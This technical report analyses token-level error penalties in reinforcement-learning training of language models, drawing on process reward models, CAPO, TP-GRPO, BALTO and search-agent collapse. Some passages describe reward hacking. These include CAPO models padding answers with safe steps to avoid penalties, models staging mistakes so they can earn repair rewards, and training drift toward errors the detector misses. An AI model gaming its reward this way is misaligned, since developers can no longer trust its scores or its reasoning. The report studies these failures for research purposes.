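| 4. £8 − £0.08 = £7.92 | Yes | Yes | Incorrect (propagation) |
| 5. Discount should be £0.80 | Yes | No | Correct (cessation) |
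| 6. Answer £7.30 | Yes | Yes | Incorrect |

Whether step 4 counts as correct still depends on the definition. CAPO's judge should accept it, as should the detector in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which checks whether each step is valid given the steps before it.

Yang, He and colleagues first tested how well existing process reward models classify solutions in which the model made a mistake and corrected it. They compared these with error-free solutions, and both sets had correct final answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B classified 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones as correct. The figures were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd.

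To build better training data, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write long solutions to competition problems, and OpenAI's o1 labelled each step using the two rules. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's judgements, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The checkers could see each verdict and the reasons for it, which may have made them more inclined to agree. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on 1.7 million samples. They tested whether it could pick a right answer from 64 candidates and whether it judged individual steps correctly (all figures in per cent):

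| Process reward model | Right answers picked, MATH-500 | Right answers picked, AIME 2024 | Correct steps it accepted | Accepted steps that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 71.2 | 13.3 | 96.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.6 | 16.7 | 97.2 | 63.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 77.8 | 26.7 | 37.6 | 86.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 75.4 | 13.3 | 35.1 | 93.6 |
| Yang, He and colleagues | 81.6 | 26.7 | 80.6 | 85.0 |

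For an error-token penalty, the column on accepted correct steps matters most. Math-Shepherd and Skywork would wrongly flag more than 60% of the correct steps in these long solutions, and the new model would flag about 19%. The first two models in the table flag very few correct steps, but they miss many incorrect ones. The step test probably favours the new model, because its labels come partly from o1 applying the same rules.

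The labels after the first error account for little of the improvement. In a separate comparison, a model trained on all the labels picked the right answer to 79.2% of MATH-500 problems, and one trained only on steps up to the first error picked it for 78.0%. The second approach also reached 79.2% with extra solutions to make up the number of labelled steps. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the three versions got seven, six and five right. Much of the lead over older models may therefore come from training on long solutions with good labels. The comparison also does not test the rule of labelling later steps wrong, because the restricted versions ignored those steps. Yang, He and colleagues used their model only to choose between answers and guide a search, so they did not test its labels as penalties.

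### A detector with a separate rule for reflection

He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, did train with such labels. Their detector is a generative process reward model, which writes out an assessment instead of only producing a score. In an answer with a correct final result, it finds the reflection (the text that identifies an earlier mistake), traces the mistake back to the step that caused it, and then evaluates the steps in between. It counts the reflection itself as correct because the researchers wanted to avoid suppressing self-correction.

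The method, TP-GRPO, merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into blocks. Each correct block gets $r$ and each incorrect block gets $-r$, where $r$ is a constant times the share of right answers in the group. The last block instead gets the usual GRPO advantage. Because correct and incorrect blocks alternate, the rewards and penalties cancel when training sums them from any correct block to the end. Suppose run B had ended with the right answer, £7.20, in a group where six of eight answers were right. Steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 would get the usual +0.58, and steps 3 and 4 would get $0.58 - r$. If the constant is 0.5, $r$ is 0.375 and the error gets about +0.20, so training would still reward the error, but less than the repair.

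For wrong answers, the detector compares the reasoning with the short solution that the model writes up at the end. Steps that reappear there get the full penalty, and the others get none. This works badly for the real run B. The written solution would use the four groups, the £8, the £0.80 discount and the £7.30, so the penalty would fall on steps 1, 2, 5 and 6. The £0.08 would go unpenalised because the model had already abandoned it. He et al. acknowledge that their method penalises some correct steps, but they accept this because the detector only has to compare two texts, not solve the problem.

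When an answer is right, the detector finds errors through the model's own admissions, so it would probably miss an error that the model fixes silently. Training would then mainly discourage the kinds of error that the model later admits, and could leave more of the kinds it doesn't admit.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TP-GRPO averaged 50.1% over five mathematics benchmarks after 140 training steps, while the researchers' own GRPO run averaged 49.6% after 850. On a 7-billion-parameter model, TP-GRPO reached 67.2% after 214 steps, compared with 65.3% for GRPO after 400. The step counts exclude the sampled answers that TP-GRPO discarded, and the researchers used benchmark scores to choose which version of the smaller model to report. Their ablations remove the step rewards from all correct answers or from all wrong ones, so they don't isolate the effect of the rule for reflection.

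### Repair attempts in failed answers

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, found that checking, reflection and error correction appear more often in failed answers than in successful ones, partly because failed answers are longer. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) similarly reports more words such as "wait" and "but" in failed answers. These words appear where the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain, which is also where penalties have the strongest effect.

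Yang, Ye and colleagues also tested whether wrong answers are worth imitating. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 long answers that were all wrong, and another on 19,000 right answers to the same questions. The copy trained on wrong answers scored 41.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.8% for the copy trained on right answers and 10.0% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. The wrong answers contained a lot of useful reasoning. But much of the gain may come from learning to reason at length, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repairs after an error from that of good reasoning before it.

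The training method from Yang, Ye and colleagues uses nearly the same propagation and cessation rules. A judge model and a process reward model both assess each step of a failed answer. If both accept a step, the method multiplies that step's penalty by a number $\beta$ between −1 and 1. In the pen example, every token of run B would start at −0.75, because this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With $\beta$ at 0.2, an accepted step 5 would get −0.15, and with $\beta$ at −0.2 it would get +0.15. Yang, Ye and colleagues report that the method beat its baselines in mathematics and coding. They also found that training on successful answers alone lowered the starting model's AIME 2024 score by 7.5 points, and that all the methods that used failed answers did better than training on successful answers alone.

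### What the penalty teaches

The worry is that a model penalised for everything after an error learns to defend the error instead of admitting and repairing it. The update rule doesn't make this inevitable. Suppose that after step 4 the model stops with £7.92 in 90% of cases and rechecks the discount in 10%. Stopping always gives a wrong answer, and rechecking gives a right one half the time. Failed answers get an advantage of −1 on everything after the error, and successful answers get zero. The average advantage is then −1 for stopping and −0.5 for rechecking. When the model samples its own answers, the average change in an option's logit is

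$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i \Big(A_i - \sum_j p_j A_j\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the option's probability and $A_i$ its average advantage. The sum is −0.95, so the logit for rechecking rises by $0.045\eta$ and the logit for stopping falls by the same amount. Rechecking becomes more likely even though half of the rechecks received a penalty, because stopping receives one every time.

Training on stored answers can reverse this result. Suppose another model wrote the answers and rechecked in 10% of cases, but the model in training rechecks in only 2%. The logit for rechecking then changes by $\eta\,(0.1 \times -0.5 + 0.02 \times 0.95)$, or about $-0.031\eta$, so the model rechecks even less often.

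The effect also depends on whether the detector penalises successful repairs. If it applies the −1 after every error, whatever the final answer, stopping and rechecking have the same average advantage, so the model doesn't learn which is better. The problem is worse if training sums a separate penalty for each step, as GRPO with step rewards normally does after rescaling them. Stopping after step 4 adds no further penalty, but a repair that takes two more steps adds −2. If the repair has an even chance of success, it is worthwhile only when the reward for a right answer is more than 4, and with a smaller reward the model would learn to leave the mistake uncorrected.

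Labels based on propagation and cessation do better here. They penalise the model for building on the £0.08 but not for questioning that figure, so training shifts probability towards correcting the error. This is a reason to penalise step 4 even though its subtraction is valid, but the penalty could also make similar subtractions less likely elsewhere.

### Evidence on self-correction

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether penalising the tokens after an error reduces checking, backtracking or self-correction. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) found that stronger models rarely backtracked in spatial puzzles, and suggests that their training had penalised self-correction. It did not vary the training, and models that backtracked more were less accurate, so the stronger ones may have needed to backtrack less. *Emergent Search and Backtracking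 in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found a correlation in the opposite direction, with accuracy 34% higher on questions where the model changed its answer partway.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) study a closer case in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, though the corrections come from outside the model. A model answers a question, a challenger argues against the answer, and the model decides whether to change it. Their training gave the same penalty for giving up a right answer as for refusing a valid correction. After training, Qwen3-8B kept its right answers against wrong challenges in 88.9% of cases, up from 53.3%. But when it was wrong and the challenger was right, it ended on the right answer in only 53.3% of cases, down from 84.1%. Overall accuracy under challenge rose by about 12 points on these questions, even though the model defended more of its errors. An experiment on error-token penalties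 would therefore have to measure how often the model corrects its errors, separately from its overall accuracy.

Such an experiment could train copies of one model on the same answers with the same detector. One copy would receive a penalty on the first error only, another on everything from the first error onwards, and a third on errors and propagation steps but not repairs. Each copy would have to receive the same total penalty, since a whole suffix contains far more tokens than one step. The researchers would give each copy partial solutions with a planted mistake, such as the first three steps of run A, and count how often it identifies the mistake, corrects it and reaches £7.20. Partial solutions without mistakes would show how often it changes a correct step. If the copy penalised on the whole suffix repaired fewer planted mistakes than the copy penalised on the first error, the worry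 would be justified. Running the comparison with both fresh and stored answers would test the calculation above.

Tools for measuring this already exist. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) finds self-corrections by searching for words such as "wait" and "mistake", and 94 of 100 manually checked matches were genuine. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) is stricter, requiring the model to identify a flaw and change direction. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) also grades where the model returns to. In run A, going back from step 4 to the end of step 2 would be a perfect backtrack because it keeps all the sound work. Going back to the end of step 1 would be correct but discard step 2 unnecessarily.

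### Paying for repairs

Rewarding every repair creates the opposite risk, because a model can earn the reward by making a mistake and then fixing it. Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing this exploit in their own code but give no figures. SCoRe, a 2024 method by Kumar and colleagues that Abbasloo and Cheng reimplemented for comparison, has the same incentive. The model answers twice, each right answer earns 1, and the second attempt also earns a bonus of ten times its improvement over the first. Two right answers therefore earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11.

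SCoRe limits the risk by first training the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's behaviour. In Abbasloo and Cheng's runs, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% on Gemma-2 9B, though four other training methods reached about 37% on Gemma. The incentive to stage a mistake could explain that shortfall, but SCoRe's results on Gemma also varied widely between runs. Abbasloo and Cheng's own reward gives no advantage to a staged mistake. A wrong first answer followed by a right one can receive at most 2.4, which is the total for a right first answer, a right final answer and a correct verdict on the challenge.

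Rewarding repairs only when the final answer is right doesn't solve the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this rule for rewards on behaviour in general, after a training run in which the total reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The rule stops a model from earning reward for empty reflection in wrong answers. But a model could still earn reward by staging a mistake and repairing it, as long as the final answer is right. An honest repair like step 5 of run B would earn nothing, because a later slip made the final answer wrong.

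If each step's advantage is the change in success probability over that step, a model gains nothing by staging an error and then repairing it. In run B the probability is 0.90 before the error and 0.85 after the repair, so the two advantages sum to −0.05, however large the repair's own advantage is. Penalising only the error tokens also avoids encouraging staged errors, because it doesn't reward repairs. TP-GRPO gives repairs no bonus beyond the usual reward for a right answer.

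Developers can also reward the model for repairing mistakes without giving it a reason to make them. *ScRPO* (2025) puts a failed answer into the prompt, asks the model to analyse it and try again, and applies the training update only to the tokens of the analysis. The reward depends on whether the new answer is right, so a correct analysis is still penalised if the model then makes a new mistake. Rewards for analyses that lead to right answers can offset this penalty. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) corrupts correct calls to outside tools and trains the model to repair them. The model gets no reward for causing these errors, but they may differ from the ones it makes itself.

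## Penalties that are too strong or cover too much

A penalty can do harm even when the detector finds the right error. It can be so large that avoiding flagged steps matters more than solving the problem. It can also fall on a whole sentence or answer when only one number is wrong.

### When avoiding errors pays better than solving the problem

CAPO, in which a judge model flags false steps, combines a reward for the final answer with a penalty for the flags. Xie and colleagues give the token at position $t$ the reward

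$$R_t = C\,r - P\cdot\mathbf{1}[t \text{ is flagged}]$$

where $r$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $C$ is the size of the reward and $P$ the size of the penalty. They recommend 2 for $C$ and 1 for $P$. Raising $P$ changes the order of the four possible cases:

| Token | $P = 1$ | $P = 2$ | $P = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, not flagged | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Right answer, flagged | +1 | 0 | −3 |
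| Wrong answer, not flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, flagged | −1 | −2 | −5 |

When $P$ is 1, every token of a right answer scores higher than any token of a wrong one. When $P$ is 2, a flagged token in a right answer scores the same as a sound token in a wrong answer, and when $P$ is 5, the flagged token scores much lower.

Xie and colleagues tried four penalty sizes on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with $C$ fixed at 2. These are the scores on three mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

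| Training | MATH | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 16.0 | 26.1 | 29.9 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 17.0 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| CAPO, $P = 0.1$ | 47.8 | 17.6 | 22.5 | 29.3 |
| CAPO, $P = 1$ | 47.6 | 19.1 | 23.9 | 30.2 |
| CAPO, $P = 2$ | 51.1 | 17.5 | 19.9 | 29.5 |
| CAPO, $P = 5$ | 46.8 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 26.2 |

The CAPO averages are calculated from the three scores because the averages Xie and colleagues report for these runs don't match those scores. Results for penalties from 0.1 to 2 are within a point of each other, so the size of the penalty seems to matter little in that range. With a penalty of 5, the model does worse than with plain GRPO and worse than it did before this training.

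In the run with the largest penalty, answers grew longer and the average reward per token rose while accuracy fell. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write long, simple, correct steps, which avoid penalties without leading to the right answer.

The normalisation helps to explain this. CAPO subtracts the average reward of all tokens in the group, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right and contain no errors, the judge flags a quarter of each wrong answer, and all eight have the same length. The advantages are then:

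| Token | $P = 1$ | $P = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.62 | +1.04 |
| Wrong answer, not flagged | −0.30 | +0.19 |
| Wrong answer, flagged | −1.26 | −1.95 |

The larger penalty lowers the group's average below zero, so a token that scores zero is above average. The model is therefore rewarded for every step that the judge accepts, even in an answer that fails. In this group, this happens once $P$ exceeds about 2.7. VPPO also rewards sound steps in failed answers to hard questions, but only before the first error, and it still had to deal with step inflation. With a large $P$, CAPO would reward harmless steps anywhere in the answer.

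The warning sign is reward per token rising while accuracy falls. Longer answers alone don't indicate a problem, since answers also grew longer in a successful CAPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose as they did.

Xie and colleagues also argue that the penalty becomes more useful as training goes on. A weak model may write several sound steps and still fail, so learning to write sound steps does little to improve its accuracy at first. Later, when most answers to a question are right, the penalty can still separate good reasoning from reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. This would favour starting with a small $P$ and raising it during training.

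### How averaging changes the force of a penalty

The value of $\lambda$ does not by itself determine how strong an error-token penalty is. Training programs average over tokens before they update the model, and the number they divide by can matter more than $\lambda$. If an answer has 200 tokens and the detector flags 10 of them, dividing by the 10 flagged tokens instead of all 200 makes the penalty 20 times stronger. The force on each flagged token also depends on the answer:

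| Answer | Dividing by all its tokens | Dividing by its flagged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 flagged | 0.005λ | 0.1λ |
| 400 tokens, 10 flagged | 0.0025λ | 0.1λ |
| 200 tokens, 1 flagged | 0.005λ | λ |

If the penalty is divided by the total number of tokens, padding an answer to twice its length halves the penalty on its errors. Dividing by the number of flagged tokens removes that effect, but a token flagged on its own then gets ten times the penalty of a token flagged with nine others, which is bad if the flag is wrong. Dividing by a fixed number avoids both problems.

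Many training runs use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each update according to the size of recent ones. Adam would largely cancel a 20-fold increase in every term of the update. But if the program still divides the rewards for right answers by the total number of tokens in those answers, the penalties become 20 times stronger relative to the rewards, and Adam can't correct that imbalance.

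*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes how dividing by answer length, as standard GRPO does, affects a system that lists objects in crowded images. Early in training, short lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, and each of their tokens also counted for more, so the model learned to list fewer objects. Dividing by a fixed number instead removes this bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the bias shortens answers when accuracy is high and lengthens them when accuracy is low, since each token of a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty. It finds the effect fairly small in GRPO, where rewards and penalties roughly balance, and larger in a variant that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens.

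The common alternative is to average over all tokens in the group at once. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, show that the weight of the penalties then depends on how long the wrong answers are. With rewards of 1 and 0, the objective is proportional to

$$\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-$$

where $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of right and wrong answers, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average contributions of their tokens before the advantage is applied. If right answers average 400 tokens and wrong ones 600, the penalties get one and a half times the weight of the rewards. Wrong answers were consistently longer in their training runs, so the penalties had too much influence.

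Their remedy averages the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of answers in that group. They tested it with two models and two training sets, and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks. At the end of training, it was the most accurate of the three methods in three of the four combinations of model and training set, by 2.1 points in one and about 0.3 in the other two. It had the highest peak accuracy during training in only two combinations.

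With an error-token penalty, the rewards could instead outweigh the penalties. If right answers get rewards on all 400 of their tokens and wrong answers get penalties on only 10, averaging over the whole group gives the penalties very little weight. Raising $\lambda$ to compensate also increases the penalty on every wrongly flagged token.

### Penalising false claims without losing true ones

A penalty can also cover too much text. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies this outside mathematics, in models that answer questions from reference documents. These models hallucinate, making claims the documents don't support. In Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions, false tokens made up only 2.8% of an answer on average. But when the model answered each question eight times, 94.7% of the questions had at least one answer with a false claim. Penalising whole answers would therefore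 penalise a lot of true text.

BALTO turns false claims into token penalties in three steps:

1. A larger language model lists the factual claims in an answer and compares each one with the documents.
2. For each false claim, it copies out the shortest piece of text that contains the mistake.
3. A program finds that text in the answer and converts its position into token numbers.

If the answer says "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the figure is wrong, the penalty applies to "11.4%". If the evaluator can't isolate the faulty part, it applies to the whole claim.

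BALTO also rewards the true claims in the same answer. If an answer has $N^-$ false tokens and $N^+$ tokens in true claims, the advantages are

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is false} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a true claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With 6 false tokens and 120 true ones, each true token gets +0.05, and the rewards and penalties sum to zero. An answer with no true claims gets only penalties, while one with no false claims gets no update, because rewarding it might teach the model to pad its answers with safe facts.

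Li and colleagues say that this balance moves probability from false content to true content. But the probabilities at each position sum to one separately, so rewarding a true claim elsewhere doesn't raise the probability of the correct revenue figure. The reward mainly protects true claims from the penalty's side effects, through the weights that different contexts share.

They tested several variants on Qwen3-8B with the financial questions. The first column of results gives the share of answers without a false claim. The second gives the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question (both in per cent):

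| Training | No false claims | At least as many claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | Reference |
| GRPO, rewarding the share of true claims | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| Penalties only | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| Half the usual rewards | 87.5 | 43.4 |
| Twice the usual rewards | 90.2 | 54.1 |
| A fixed +1 for true tokens | 49.6 | 77.4 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 |

The "penalties only" row shows the effect of penalising error tokens without adding any rewards. This alone more than doubled the share of answers without false claims. Adding balanced rewards gave better results on both measures, but fixed rewards made the model write more claims, many of them false.

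Penalising the whole claim instead of only the faulty words lowered faithfulness by 10 points and informativeness by 11, leaving both below GRPO's scores. This is the most direct evidence in this report that a penalty can be applied to the right error and still cover too much.

It is hard to judge from the second column whether BALTO itself makes answers less informative. The untrained model scores 100% by definition, because the test compares its answers with themselves. If that model answered each question twice, the number of claims would also vary, and the second answer would have at least as many as the first in at least half of cases on average. A score of 57.9% may therefore reflect little or no loss of information, while 36.1% shows a real loss. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, BALTO scored 42.1% on the same questions, so that trained model did leave out information.

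The model that flagged claims during training also measured faithfulness in the tests, which could favour the methods trained with it. Li and colleagues also used a different model to compare whole answers, and it rated BALTO above three other training methods in 11 of 12 comparisons. Human checks on 90 answers found that 81.3% of the claims the evaluator flagged as false were false, so about one flag in five was wrong.

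When Li and colleagues wrongly flagged 20% of the true tokens as false, the share of answers without false claims fell from 92.5% to 76.5%. Removing the flags from 20% of the false tokens lowered it only to 87.5%. The comparison is uneven because true tokens are far more common. In an answer with 500 true tokens and 28 false ones, the first change would add 100 wrong penalties, while the second would remove about 6 correct ones. The comparison shows that even a small error rate on common tokens can make wrong penalties outnumber correct ones, but not that one wrong flag does more harm than one missed error.

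Li and colleagues also prove that their updates are less noisy than GRPO's if fewer than $\sqrt{T}/2$ of an answer's $T$ tokens are false. For a 400-token answer, the limit is 10 false tokens. At the average false-token rate of 2.8%, the guarantee covers only answers shorter than about 325 tokens. The proof also leaves out clipping and differences in averaging, so it supports sparse penalties in principle more than it explains the measured gains.

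### When the detector can't find the fault

A penalty applied only to error tokens does nothing when the detector misses the fault in a wrong answer. If no tokens are flagged, CAPO falls back on the final answer and gives every token of the wrong answer a reward of zero, which normalisation usually turns into the same mild penalty on each. This is close to GRPO, so it also penalises correct steps, but the wrong answer still gets a penalty.

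This fallback works only if $P$ is moderate. If $P$ were 5 in the earlier group with two right answers out of eight, every token in a wrong answer without flags would get a positive advantage. Training would then reinforce any mistake that the judge failed to flag.

BALTO's fallback is narrower because the evaluator has already identified the false claim. The fallback penalises that whole claim, perhaps a dozen tokens instead of several hundred. Penalising all false claims this way gave poor results, which suggests using the fallback rarely, but those results don't show how much harm it does in the few cases that need it.

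Spreading a signal evenly across tokens is probably safer than guessing which tokens it should apply to. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, equal weights left the score on one benchmark almost unchanged, whereas random weights lowered it sharply. Equal weights are a weak signal, but on average they still distinguish failed answers from successful ones, which a confident flag on the wrong token does not do.

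### The collapse of search agents

Penalising whole answers seems especially risky when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Each search returned three passages, and the model could take up to three turns. They rewarded only final answers that matched the reference exactly, and excluded the tokens in the retrieved passages from training because the model hadn't written them. With plain GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 training steps, and their rewards fell to zero.

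The collapse began with lazy likelihood displacement, in which right answers gain little probability or even lose some. Deng and colleagues had already found this in mathematics. In one run, the reward rose at first while the probability of right answers stayed flat. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability fell slowly, though the reward was still rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the updates became extremely large, and the model broke down.

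Deng and colleagues call this a death spiral. As the model becomes less sure of its answers, it assigns their tokens lower probabilities, and penalties push hardest on unlikely tokens. The stronger push also makes similar tokens in right answers less likely, so the model is even less sure of its next round of answers. Using the single-update test from the mathematics experiments, the team found that right answers became less likely for more than half of the questions between steps 120 and 140.

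Many of the penalties fell on good searches. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a right answer. The model had searched correctly and then made a mistake, but GRPO gave the whole answer a negative advantage. The probability of the first query fell faster than that of the text in the second turn, and the model eventually began to write nonsense there.

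Their remedy, called LLDS, leaves the penalties in place and adds a cost for making good answers less likely. It applies to answers with a positive or zero advantage. For each turn of such an answer, the cost is

$$\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Big]\sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k), \qquad \Delta_k = \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_k)$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the fall in the log-probability of token $k$ since the previous policy. There is no cost if the turn as a whole has become more likely. Otherwise, the cost counts only the tokens that have become less likely.

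The strength of this protection matters too. Without it, a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 200. With a weight of 0.01, the model collapsed around step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 it was still training normally at step 500. On seven question-answering benchmarks, LLDS raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's average score from 35.0% to 48.0%. For the 3-billion-parameter base model, a version that protects the final answer less strongly raised the average from 31.2% to 44.0%, a relative gain of 41%, not the 45.2% that Deng and colleagues report.

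These results show that keeping right answers from losing probability prevents the collapse. They don't show how much of the collapse came from penalties on good searches, because the remedy stops right answers from losing probability for any reason. PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate success at each token, was more stable on the same kind of task, which also suggests that GRPO's uniform advantages contributed to the collapse.

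### Training on penalties alone

Penalties can also help, even when a model is trained on nothing else. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, penalising wrong answers and giving no reward for right ones. The models improved, and often matched or beat models trained with PPO or GRPO, particularly when they had many attempts at each question. Zhu and colleagues explain that a penalty moves probability to other answers that were already fairly likely under the model, which preserves more variety than rewarding the answers that happened to succeed.

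The two findings are compatible if the model's other options are usually good. A model that already knows a lot of mathematics may have the right step as its second choice, as with the £0.80 discount in the pen example. Training repeatedly penalised the search agents for a correct first query, and many of the alternatives were worse. The agents also had to continue from retrieved text unlike their own writing, which made their later tokens less likely and so more exposed to strong penalties.

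BALTO's penalties-only variant falls between these cases. It made answers much more faithful but less informative, and it did worse than training with balanced rewards. Penalties alone can therefore teach a model something useful, but they do little to preserve good content that depends on the same weights as the errors.

### Softer weights

Developers can also vary the size of the penalty. One version of CAPO replaces the vote with a penalty proportional to the share of readings that flag a step, so a step flagged in one of four readings gets a quarter of the full penalty. With this version, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.2% in mathematics, compared with 34.4% with a single reading. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 14.2%, compared with 13.9% with a single reading.

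The lack of improvement is expected, because averaging makes the penalties less erratic without changing the share that is misplaced. The judge in the earlier example misplaced 53% of its penalties, and it still does when averaging gives false steps 80% of the full penalty and sound steps 10%. Squaring the share of readings would reduce the misplaced part to about 30% if the readings were independent, because it shrinks the penalty most where the readings disagree.

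Reversing the sign of an advantage is a much stronger change than shrinking it. FSPO, another method in the comparison by Li and colleagues, starts from GRPO's advantages and reverses their sign for true claims in poor answers and false claims in good ones, so true claims always get a reward and false claims always get a penalty. On the financial questions, 82.0% of FSPO's answers made at least as many claims as the untrained model's, but only 59.4% were free of false claims, compared with 91.7% for GRPO. The fixed reward of +1 had a similar effect. In both cases, rewards on many true tokens can outweigh penalties on a few false ones, so the model learns to make more claims without learning well enough to avoid false ones.

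## How misplaced penalties could entrench unintended behaviour

One misplaced penalty barely changes a model, but training applies penalties repeatedly. If the detector keeps making the same mistakes, small differences in how often it flags each kind of step add up, and the model drifts towards the steps it flags less often.

### When penalties favour the sound step

Suppose the model can continue an answer with either a sound step or a faulty one. The detector flags the sound step a fraction $f$ of the time and the faulty one a fraction $d$ of the time, and each flag costs $\lambda$. If training uses only these penalties, the expected reward is $-\lambda f$ for the sound step and $-\lambda d$ for the faulty one. Assume also that the log-odds of the two steps, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, grow with the difference in expected reward. After an amount of training $t$, they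 are

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{sound}}(t)}{p_{\text{faulty}}(t)} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{sound}}(0)}{p_{\text{faulty}}(0)} + \lambda\,(d-f)\,t$$

Training makes the sound step more likely relative to the faulty one only if $d$ exceeds $f$. If the two rates are equal, training changes nothing on average, and if $f$ is higher, training favours the faulty step.

The earlier detector meets this condition even though it misplaced 53% of its penalties, because it flagged 80% of false steps and only 10% of sound ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the sound step gains 0.70 per unit of training. The effect on the choice between two steps depends on how often the detector flags each one when it occurs, not on how common each one is.

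*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the log-odds rule for training that weighs expected reward against distance from the current policy. The plain policy-gradient update gives the same condition when there are two options, but it changes the odds slowly when either is rare.

### An error that the detector rarely sees

Real detectors catch some errors far more often than others, so a single value of $d$ can hide a problem. Suppose the model can begin the pen question in three ways. It can correctly put the 12 pens into four groups. It can wrongly put them into three groups, which the detector usually flags. Or it can start from the rounded price of £0.67 per pen, as in the earlier example, and end up 4p too high. The detector rarely flags the rounding, so this is the hidden error.

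All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The model starts with shares of 80% for the sound step, 18% for the visible error and 2% for the hidden error, and the detector flags them 10%, 90% and 2% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the hidden error gains 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 on the sound step per unit of training. The sound step starts out 40 times as common, so the hidden error draws level after

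$$t = \frac{\ln 40}{0.08} \approx 46$$

Over the course of training, the shares change as follows (in per cent):

| Units of training | Sound step | Visible error | Hidden error | Steps the detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 24.2 |
| 5 | 96.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 94.7 | under 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 89.0 | under 0.1 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| 46 | 50.2 | under 0.1 | 49.8 | 6.0 |
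| 80 | 6.2 | under 0.1 | 93.8 | 2.5 |

Training works well for the first five units. The visible error almost disappears and the sound step reaches 96%. That percentage then falls, even though the detector keeps flagging fewer steps. A developer who watched only the number of flags would see steady improvement throughout.

The detector never changes, but the share of the model's errors it catches falls from 81% at the start to 11% after five units and 2% after ten. This happens because most of the errors are visible at first, while those that remain are the ones the detector can't detect. The sound step stops gaining once the detector flags the remaining errors no more often than it flags sound steps.

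How fast this happens depends heavily on the update rule. Under the plain policy gradient, the push on each option is also proportional to its probability. The hidden error then falls further behind the sound step at first, because most of the probability lost by the visible error goes to the sound step. The hidden error would need thousands of units to match the sound step's probability, instead of 46, and a real training run could well end before then. The speed also depends on the hidden error's starting probability. Under the log-odds rule, a hidden error that began at 0.02% instead of 2% would match the sound step after about 104 units.

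### What an outcome reward changes

Now add a reward of 1 for a right final answer. Let $S_s$ and $S_h$ be the success probabilities after the sound step and the hidden error, and let $h$ be the rate at which the detector flags the hidden error. Per unit of training, the log-odds of the sound step against the hidden error change by

$$(S_s - S_h) - \lambda\,(f - h)$$

With flag rates of 10% and 2% and $\lambda = 1$, the outcome reward reverses the drift if the sound step raises the expected reward by more than 0.08. In the earlier figures, the success probability was 0.85 after the pens were in four groups and 0.30 after the rounding. The difference is 0.55. Subtracting 0.08 leaves the sound step with a gain of 0.47 per unit, so the rounding disappears.

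A stronger penalty weakens this protection. With $\lambda = 5$, the sound step would have to raise the expected reward by more than 0.40. This adds to the risk that a model trained with a very large penalty learns to write safe steps instead of solving the problem, as happened with CAPO.

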